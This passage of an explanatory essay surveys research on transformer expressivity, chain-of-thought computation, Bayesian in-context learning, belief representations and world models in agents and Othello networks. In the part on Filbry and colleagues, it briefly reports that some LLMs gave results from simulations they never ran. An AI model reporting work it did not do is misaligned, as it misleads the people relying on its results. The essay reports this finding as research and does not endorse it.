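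*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that, under this assumption, fixed-depth networks can't do noticeably better than chance on random series of moves, so their failures aren't limited to a few contrived series. The proof starts with a hard series, inserts a random rearrangement followed by its reverse between each move and the next, and merges each inserted piece with the move beside it. The result is a random-looking series from which one can easily recover the answer to the original. If a fixed-depth network did noticeably better than chance on random series, one could run it on many such scrambled copies in parallel and compare the answers. That would solve the hard series at fixed depth, which the assumption rules out.

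### Whether the assumption still lacks a proof

That TC⁰ and NC¹ differ was still a conjecture in November 2026, when *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* relied on it. This could change, because AI systems have been settling old questions in complexity theory quickly. OpenAI released a large batch of results in October, but none of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science papers in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has a title announcing this separation. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT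 HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would still leave the question about the cups open, because TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie within P.

Even if the classes turned out to be equal, ordinary transformers might be unable to track the cups in one pass, because TC⁰ is only an upper bound on what they can do. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), transformers can solve all the problems in TC⁰ if their vectors can get considerably longer as the input does. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a conjecture that transformers with vectors of fixed length can't solve all of them.

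Another limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is, so a single pass can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits lack gates that can count. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. A real transformer therefore can't track even two cups in a single pass if the list is long enough.

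All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. If a network needed one layer for each round of pairwise combining, 32 layers could combine about four billion swaps, far more than its input could hold. The TC⁰ limit therefore can't explain why a model makes a mistake on a list of thirty swaps.

### Writing down the arrangement

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can read its own output. Suppose the model writes the order of the cups after every swap. It starts from ABCDE, exchanges places 2 and 4, and writes ADCBE. It then exchanges places 1 and 2 and writes DACBE. For each entry, the model only has to find the last order it wrote and apply one swap, which is as easy at the three-thousandth swap as at the third. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) notes that because the arrangement fits in seven bits, a model can carry it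 forward in a few tokens and work through the input in chunks. The effective depth of the computation is then the number of rounds multiplied by the number of layers.

The same approach works for any algorithm. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes how to construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per step. A Turing machine overwrites its tape, but a transformer can only add to its text, so each token records a change: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current square, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. An accountant who can't erase entries can work out a balance in much the same way.

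The number of written steps matters a great deal. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results:

- If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within TC⁰.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.
- If it is unlimited, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, even with the softmax attention that real LLMs use.

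A few notes on a very long series of swaps are therefore not enough, but one note per swap is.

In some of these proofs, the precision of the network's numbers still grows with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids this by using numbers that take only three values. Each network can run a given Turing machine only up to a chosen number of steps, and the number of layers it needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of that limit.

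### A universal computer made from Gemini

In these proofs, researchers choose the weights to suit the purpose. LLMs get their weights from training, and they can read only a limited stretch of text at once, often a few hundred thousand tokens. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that an existing LLM could be part of a universal computer despite both constraints.

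They used a Lag system, a type of machine that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. It has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. The string works like a queue, so whatever the system writes at the back eventually reaches the front. A few rules output two symbols instead of one, which lengthens the string and so lets the system's memory grow.

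Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They then wrote a single prompt that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly, with the software always choosing the most probable token. Each step depends on only two symbols, so checking the 2,027 cases guarantees correct computations of any length.

Here, the software puts each new token at the end of a string that may be much longer than the model's input, and moves the model along the string one symbol at a time. In normal use, each new token goes directly after the text the model has just read. The computation is extremely slow. With 100 symbols in memory, moving the simulated machine one square to the right takes nearly a million steps.

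Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that Gemini with this form of decoding is a general-purpose computer. The conclusion is correct, but Gemini contributes very little to the computation. It serves as a lookup table with 2,027 entries, and a person with a printed list could replace it. The system is universal because it combines a loop and a growing string with a table that people designed. As with Rule 110, universality doesn't imply that the system could find a useful program for itself.

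### What training finds

An architecture can allow a procedure that training never finds. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) trained small transformers, along with S4 and Mamba, on two puzzles, each with 60 possible states. The first used the 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps, which fixed-depth threshold circuits presumably can't track. The second used a solvable group of the same size, which those circuits can track. As the sequences grew, the networks needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy on both puzzles, although theory predicted this only for the first. The second puzzle may have had a fixed-depth solution that training couldn't find.

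Training can find sensible procedures. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that trained transformers learned one of two methods for tracking rearrangements. Some combined neighbouring moves, much like the tree described above. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combined moves to narrow down the rest. Networks that used only the first method tended to generalize better.

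Length generalization means generalizing to inputs longer than those in training, and testing for it can reveal a learned shortcut. For example, a network trained on lists of up to 64 swaps can handle all of them with six rounds of combining, so training doesn't reward it for learning to do a seventh. It could be perfect at 64 swaps and fail at 65. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* describes trained models whose shortcuts work at the training lengths but break down beyond them.

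Written steps should help, because the rule for updating the cups is the same at every length. But the model has to locate the right entry in an ever longer text, and its mistakes accumulate. If it gets each swap right with probability 0.999 and never corrects itself, it finishes 1,000 swaps without an error about 37% of the time:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For 10,000 swaps, the chance of completing the list without a mistake falls to about one in 22,000. To complete it nine times out of ten, the model would have to make no more than about one mistake per 95,000 swaps, unless it checks its work. The universality theorems assume that the model makes no mistakes.

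The model also has to learn to write useful steps. Developers often reward only the correct final answer, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) reports that this teaches reasoning only when the training data is suitable. A model can therefore be capable of step-by-step computation and still not learn to do it from these rewards.

A looped transformer gets more steps by sending its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If each pass combined neighbouring moves, twenty passes would handle a million swaps without written notes. Looping doesn't add memory, because the number of vectors stays the same, so a looped network would still run short of memory on some problems. Latent reasoning can add both steps and memory by feeding the network's final vector back in as an extra input instead of converting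 it to a word. Neither design guarantees length generalization, since a loop trained for six passes may go wrong on the twentieth.

A system can also do the exact bookkeeping entirely outside its neural network. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* observes that LLMs usually understand a single event correctly but make mistakes when combining many. It therefore uses the LLM to read the events and an "exact-state layer" to keep track of the result.

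### A person with and without paper

Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and the comparison with people depends on whether they have the paper. Someone watching five cups being swapped doesn't need paper. She keeps the current order in mind and can update it after each swap for as long as her attention lasts. Activity in the brain feeds back into later activity, so thinking for longer gives her more steps. But she would struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, because she would lose the intermediate results. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper.

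Attention gives a forward pass access to every token of a long document, far more than a person can hold in working memory, but the forward pass has few steps in which to use them, whereas a person can keep thinking for many steps. Writing gives the person more memory and the network more steps. In this respect, an LLM without a chain of thought is a poor model of a person thinking silently, and a looped network is a closer one because it can repeat steps without writing.

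Strictly speaking, people aren't universal computers either. A brain has a finite number of possible states, and a person who wrote one symbol every second for eighty years would produce only about 2.5 billion. Laptops and LLMs with limited context windows are also finite, as no physical object has the endless tape of a Turing machine. One could then argue that the limits of a forward pass are unimportant, since a big enough network could handle every list of swaps that anyone will ever write.

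Finite systems differ in how much more they can compute when given more time and memory. A child who has learned to add in columns can add two fifty-digit numbers without having seen any that long before, as long as her paper is wide enough. A laptop with a bigger disk can run the same sorting program on more data. A single forward pass can't use extra time, so going beyond its limit requires building and training a deeper network. An LLM that writes out its steps can use extra time until its context window is full, and it can continue past that point if it carries forward only what it needs.

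To find out whether a particular LLM has learned a procedure the way the child has learned addition, we should give it problems much longer than those in its training, without limiting its written steps. People should face the same test, but even someone who knows exactly how to add will probably forget to carry a digit somewhere in a column of a thousand numbers.

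## Drawing conclusions under uncertainty

A person tracking the five cups knows each swap for certain, but a doctor or detective usually has evidence that fits several explanations and has to decide how strongly to believe each one. Ruthenis's claim that there is only one correct way to do this goes back to a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946 and that became central to Jaynes's textbook.

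### Cox's theorem and its assumptions

Cox started with degrees of plausibility, numbers on any scale, and made two main assumptions. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. Let *F* be the function that combines two plausibilities into the plausibility of "A and B". One can reach "A and B and C" by joining A to B and then adding C, or by joining A to "B and C". The statement is the same, so the two routes must give the same number:

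*F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*) = *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*))

Multiplication satisfies this equation. Cox showed that if *F* is smooth and increasing, every solution is multiplication after a change of scale, just as adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers. A similar argument about "not" gives the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A add to one. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) describes any system that meets Cox's requirements as "just probability theory in disguise".

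The conclusion depends heavily on the smoothness condition. If someone considers a combined claim exactly as plausible as its least plausible part, her *F* picks the smaller of two numbers. This function also satisfies the equation, and Cox can exclude it only because it has a kink. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that the theorem fails when there are only finitely many statements to reason about. The equation then constrains *F* at a limited number of points, which allows other systems. Further assumptions can repair the proof, but in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* Halpern calls them all rather strong and arguably unnatural.

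The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave another argument for probability theory, based on betting. Suppose a woman treats her probability for an event as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If she gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.10, and she will collect only $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. One exists exactly when a person's stated beliefs break the rules of probability.

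### Bayes' rule and the choice of a prior

Bayes' rule follows from the multiplication rule, because "H and E" is the same statement as "E and H":

*p*(H given E) = *p*(E given H) · *p*(H) / *p*(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The prior is the probability of H before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. It then lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and the biased coin with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The posterior probability of the biased coin is therefore 0.512/(0.125 + 0.512), or about 0.80. To predict the next flip, one averages over the two possibilities:

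0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 ≈ 0.74

Someone who initially considered every degree of bias equally likely would instead put the chance of another head at (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is 4/5. Both predictions are coherent, and Bayes' rule gives no basis for choosing between them because it doesn't supply the prior.

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. His method considers all the programs that could have printed the data so far and gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The probability of the next symbol is the share of the weight that belongs to programs printing that symbol next. After 1, 1, 1, a very short program that prints 1 forever has a lot of weight, so the method favours another 1. If the data come from any process that a computer can simulate, the method's total expected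 error stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence. AIXI, the theoretical agent that cfoster0 cited against Ruthenis, makes its predictions this way.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print another symbol. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. After seeing three 1s, a predictor using a language with a short command for "three 1s, then 0s" would at first favour 0. Enough data outweigh such differences, but two Solomonoff predictors using different languages can disagree for a long time first.

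### What next-token training rewards

Imagine training a network on millions of short sequences of flips, each from one of the two coins, picked at random. Nobody tells the network that there are two coins. About 74% of the sequences that begin with three heads continue with a fourth. Training penalizes the network by −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives heads the probability *q* after three heads, its average penalty there is

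−0.74 log₂ *q* − 0.26 log₂(1 − *q*)

The expected loss is lowest when *q* is 0.74, at about 0.83 bits. A network that answered 0.8 would have an expected loss of 0.84 bits, and one that answered 0.99 would have about 1.7. Training therefore pushes the network toward exactly the Bayesian prediction, with a prior that matches how common each coin is in the data.

But the training penalty depends only on the output. For sequences of up to ten flips, a network could memorize the right prediction for each of the roughly two thousand possible histories. It could also count heads and tails and convert the counts into a probability, or keep a running estimate of which coin it is seeing. These methods would all receive the same penalty, although the memorized table would fail on sequences of eleven flips.

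### In-context learning as inference

LLMs can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose the input reads "table → table, fruit → fruit, cat →". As with the coins, the examples fit two hypotheses. The task could be to copy each word, making the answer "cat", or to translate it into French, making the answer "chat". Adding the example "dog → chien" would make translation almost certain.

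Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden task. According to *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), they proved that, in a simple setting, a model whose predictions follow its training distribution approaches the best possible predictor as the number of examples grows.

The prior depends on the training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of ball types. They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. The first has a prior limited to the urns in the training set, like the observer who knows there are only two coins. The second has a prior that allows any mixture, like the observer who answers 4/5. The networks behaved like the first predictor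 when trained on few urns and like the second when trained on many. At intermediate numbers, they generalized first and shifted to memorizing the urns as training continued.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorizing the urns gives better predictions on the training data but requires a more complex solution, so the networks do it only after enough training. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable parameters, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly describes transformers' behaviour with four Bayesian predictors, which differ in their priors and in the statistics they take from the sequence.

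### The geometry of beliefs inside transformers

With two coins, an observer's belief is one number, or a point on a line. With three possibilities, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one of them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on strings of As, Bs and Cs from a process with three hidden states. The process moves randomly between states, and each state tends to produce a different letter, so a reader can only estimate the current state. An ideal observer would revise the estimate after every letter, and the beliefs it could reach form a fractal within the triangle.

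Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the ideal beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on new inputs when they fitted the map to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the outputs collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

Another of their networks retained more information than it needed to predict the next token. Its training data consisted of two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 only if the two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer has to remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

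These networks contain the ideal observer's beliefs but don't necessarily follow its procedure. A transformer can't revise a belief letter by letter within a layer, for the same reason it can't follow the cups that way. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead. Attention calculates how far each earlier letter would shift the starting belief if that letter were the only evidence, then adds the shifts together. Older letters count for less because the hidden state may have changed since they appeared.

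This method would give a slightly wrong answer for the coins. A single head raises the probability of the biased coin from 0.50 to about 0.615, so three heads would add up to 0.85 instead of 0.80. In the network, attention likewise produces a distorted fractal, which the feed-forward part then corrects to nearly the right shape. In Marr's terms, the network solves the same problem as the observer and reaches the same representation, but uses a different algorithm.

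Transformers also simplify their beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five simultaneous hidden processes. Keeping a belief about every combination of the processes' states takes 242 dimensions, but the networks used about 10, the number needed for a separate belief about each process. Early in training, they kept these beliefs separate even when the processes were linked, which made their predictions worse.

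Such beliefs are harder to find in ordinary language because nobody knows its hidden variables. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added one. Jerpelea nudged an LLM's internal activity in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary text, occasionally switching direction, and then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear probe of this transformer identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and about 13% for guessing. The match to the ideal observer's beliefs was only moderate, with an *R*² of 0.49.

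In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's LLM Gemma-2-9B for similar structures without knowing what they might represent. For five of the 13 candidates, a mixture of components predicted the next token better than any single component did. Only one of these five had a meaning clear enough for Levinson to test whether altering it changed the model's text as expected. Altering it sometimes did, but this candidate had passed only part of the prediction test. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

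The causal evidence is better for beliefs about numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2, a small LLM from Meta, long lists of random numbers from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the bell curve, and its internal activity lay on a smooth, bent surface, at a position that depended on the mean and spread. Moving the activity along the bend shifted the predicted mean and left the spread almost unchanged, but moving it in a straight line also distorted the spread.

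Sarfati and colleagues then changed the mean from 300 to 700 after a thousand numbers. An ideal observer who assumed that the source never changes would still predict an average of about 336 after a hundred of the new numbers. Llama moved to the new mean much faster. A Bayesian who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly, so Llama's behavior isn't necessarily irrational.

### Tests that every Bayesian passes

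To find out whether a model is Bayesian at all, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on the prior. *Martingale Score* (2025) relies on one such property, that a Bayesian can't predict the direction in which new evidence will move her beliefs. After three heads, she gives the next flip a 0.741 chance of heads. Another head would raise her prediction for the following flip to 0.760, and a tail would lower it to 0.686. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the number she started with:

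0.741 × 0.760 + 0.259 × 0.686 ≈ 0.741

If an LLM learns from the examples in its prompt in a Bayesian way, its predictions should not drift on average as it extends a series of coin flips, because the flips it invents contain no new information about the coin. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it by showing LLMs the results of, for example, 50 coin flips and asking them to continue the series. Over 25 further flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, they failed more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short runs. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

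To illustrate the practical problem, they describe a drug company that uses an LLM to fill in the results of patients it hasn't yet observed. The model's prediction for a patient could depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last, although the order is irrelevant. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor gives every ordering of the same flips the same probability, for series of any length, then it predicts exactly as if it applied Bayes' rule to some prior over the coin's bias. It needn't actually apply the rule, since a program that counts heads and uses the formula that gave 4/5 would also meet the condition.

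Long runs are a severe test for any approximate reasoner because even a small chance of going astray at each step becomes large over many steps. Falck and colleagues kept their runs fairly short for this reason. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a milder failure in more ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

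*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with the theorem, across five families of models trained only to predict text. The gains from written reasoning are more striking. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave LLMs a problem about a fictional laboratory, with eight classes of protein, six experiments and all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs diverged from the correct posterior after a few experiments. When they could write out their reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answer, and most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic.

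A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. The models recognized the need for simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. With a tool for running code, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal observer.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in forecasts of real events. When the models gave related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent in nearly every test. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model can't check a new answer against what it said in a separate conversation.

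So Falck's finding doesn't hold for everything newer models do, although Filbry and colleagues did not repeat the coin test or include the strongest models of late 2026. Reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule explicitly, like the doctor who put the figures into the formula. They could have learned this from textbooks, and it doesn't make every prediction in a forward pass Bayesian.

### How people handle uncertain evidence

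Much of the case for Bayesian models of human thought comes from everyday judgments. The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict, for example, a film's total earnings from what it had earned so far, or a man's lifespan from his current age. Typical answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives when the prior comes from real statistics about films and lifespans. Perception provides further support. When people judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together, they rely on each sense roughly in proportion to its reliability.

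People do worse with explicit probabilities. In a problem from the 1960s, a bag contains either 70% red chips or 70% blue ones, and twelve draws yield eight red and four blue. The probability that the bag is mostly red is 0.97, but people typically say between 0.7 and 0.8. In medical problems they often make the opposite mistake, giving a positive test too much weight because they neglect how rare the disease is. They also break the rules of probability outright. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda, and most participants considered it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A bookmaker could exploit these beliefs, just as one could exploit the answers LLMs give in separate conversations.

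Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that it describes the problem the mind solves, and that people approximate the solution with limited time and memory. Critics object that a researcher who is free to choose the prior can make many answers look rational.

A direct comparison needs a task with a fixed prior. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has between 2 and 15 presses to find the unusual one. A red result multiplies a button's odds of being the unusual one, relative to each other button, by 1.8, while a green result divides them by five, so it takes almost three reds to cancel one green. The best strategy is to always press the available button that is currently most likely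 to be the unusual one, which succeeds 67.8% of the time.

The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best LLM, but people and LLMs lost points for different reasons. Compared with the best strategy, people lost only 1.5 percentage points through their choices of what to press and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. LLMs with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through their choices and 2.9 by misjudging the evidence. Every LLM tested gathered evidence less effectively than people did.

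Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of memory and decision-making to each player. Weak LLMs tended either to keep relying on early results or to forget them, and extended reasoning brought their use of the evidence closer to that of people. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. With high reasoning effort, the internal activity of the open model gpt-oss-20b moved from a pattern associated with C to one associated with A. With low effort, it stayed near the C pattern. The researchers didn't test whether changing this activity would change the choice. In the same study, Centaur, a family of LLMs that other researchers had trained further on records of human choices in psychology experiments, performed near chance.

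## Models of the world and planning with them

A reasoner can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly to believe that a coin is biased, but to decide how to act, she also needs to know what each action would lead to. Suppose Maya and Tom walk the same route to the station every morning. Tom has memorized the turns, left at the bakery and right at the church, while Maya knows how the streets connect. Their behaviour looks identical until a burst pipe closes the road by the church, when Tom gets lost and Maya works out a detour.

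Maya has a world model, which she can use to direct a stranger, estimate a distance, or reach the station from somewhere new. Tom has learned correlations between landmarks and turns, which may be perfectly accurate on the usual walk but are useless for anything else.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which researchers use the term "world model." In interpretability, it usually means an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state of a situation. The transformers in the last section that tracked a hidden state had a world model of this kind. In reinforcement learning, it means something that predicts how the situation will change, usually written as *P*(*s*′ given *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Maya needs both, since she has to know where she is and where each street leads. *An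 Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists wider uses, including systems that generate video.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good at a wide enough range of goals contains a world model, whether or not its designers intended one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued in 1991 that a robot can do without internal models, because the world is its own best model and the robot can keep looking at it.

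The proof assumes a simple environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can always see which state it is in. An action's effect depends only on the current state and on chance, with probabilities that never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

An agent is any fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The theorem applies to agents that, for every goal up to some depth *n*, satisfy

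*P*(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · *P*(best possible agent succeeds)

A perfect agent has a δ of 0, and a δ of 1 guarantees nothing.

The proof shows how to extract the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most *r* times in ten pushes, or if it first raises its right arm and the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, the right arm is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When *r* is 7, the left arm is better, with 62%. A perfect robot therefore switches from right to left as *r* goes from 6 to 7, which it would do only if the door's probability of opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the switch would narrow the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. By repeating this for every state, action and result, someone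 could work out the whole set of transition probabilities without looking inside the robot.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If *P* is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticky door, the bound is about 0.07 when δ is 0.1 and *n* is 100. If the robot is only guaranteed a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the bound rises to 0.21, but it falls to 0.02 if the same guarantee holds for goals of depth 10,000. So an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must still contain an accurate model if its chance of success is at least a tenth of the best possible.

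The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from its choices.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns information in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. One could extract the door's probability just as well from a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history as from the robot, although the table never predicts anything. The theorem implies that two general agents in the same environment must contain the same facts about how it works, but one might simulate the future while the other looks up an answer. It is a stronger universality result than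 the ones from computability and probability, because it derives something about an agent's contents from its competence alone, but it doesn't establish a shared algorithm.

No real agent could store the table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the depth of the goals. However, the theorem doesn't prove that simulating the future is the only compact alternative.

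Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that one failure rate covers every goal. They prove that for any δ below 1, the failure rate of an imperfect agent that considers only its goal and the current state will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if an agent's chance of completing some step is 99% of the best possible, its chance of completing that step 500 times in a row is less than 1% of the best possible.

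This means few real agents will satisfy the theorem's condition for deep goals, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed depth. Richens and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals. The world models extracted from them were still accurate on average, and they improved with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

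Lu and colleagues give a guarantee for one transition at a time. An agent that reliably handles goals involving the login page of a website must have an accurate model of logging in, even if it knows little about the rest of the site. For the sticky door with δ at 0.1 and *n* at 100, their bound is 0.03 instead of 0.07. But their basic procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it is more useful for checking an agent in a known environment than for learning about an unknown one.

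### The board inside Othello networks

Researchers have to look inside networks to find out what they model, because an LLM doesn't operate in a small, unchanging, fully observable environment. The best-known case involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses.

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. It learned to predict legal moves from these lists alone, without being given the board or the rules. A nonlinear probe could then read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with up to 98% accuracy. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even for arrangements that no real game could produce. A network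 that had only stored correlations between move sequences would have had no basis for predicting moves from these impossible positions.

A simpler, linear probe had reached only 76–79% accuracy, which raised the suspicion that the nonlinear probe was computing the board state rather than reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, whereas the earlier probes had been trained to detect whether it was black or white. Recording the board this way lets the network use the same rule for legal moves for both players. A linear probe can easily read this version of the board, and adding a vector to the network's activity is enough to change it.

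A probe can also score well by guessing, because the move list shows which squares are occupied and who played there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probe with a board on which no disc ever flips. The linear probe reached 99% accuracy and closed 92% of the gap between that board's accuracy and perfect accuracy, so the network must keep track of the flips.

The finding extends to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. Chawla and colleagues trained each of their transformers on both ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, enclosed discs disappear instead of flipping. A probe fitted to ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in this variant almost as well as a probe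 made for it. In another variant, the rules stay the same but the names of the squares are scrambled. The network's representations of the two games matched almost perfectly after a single rotation, so they reflect the structure of the game and not the names of the squares.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the original experiments as evidence that LLMs build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But a system that uses a map well may not be able to make another one, and the experiments didn't test whether the network could.

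### Orbits without Newton

A physicist who understands gravity can use it for more than predicting a planet's next position. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer could do the same. They trained one on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task to see how it would generalize.

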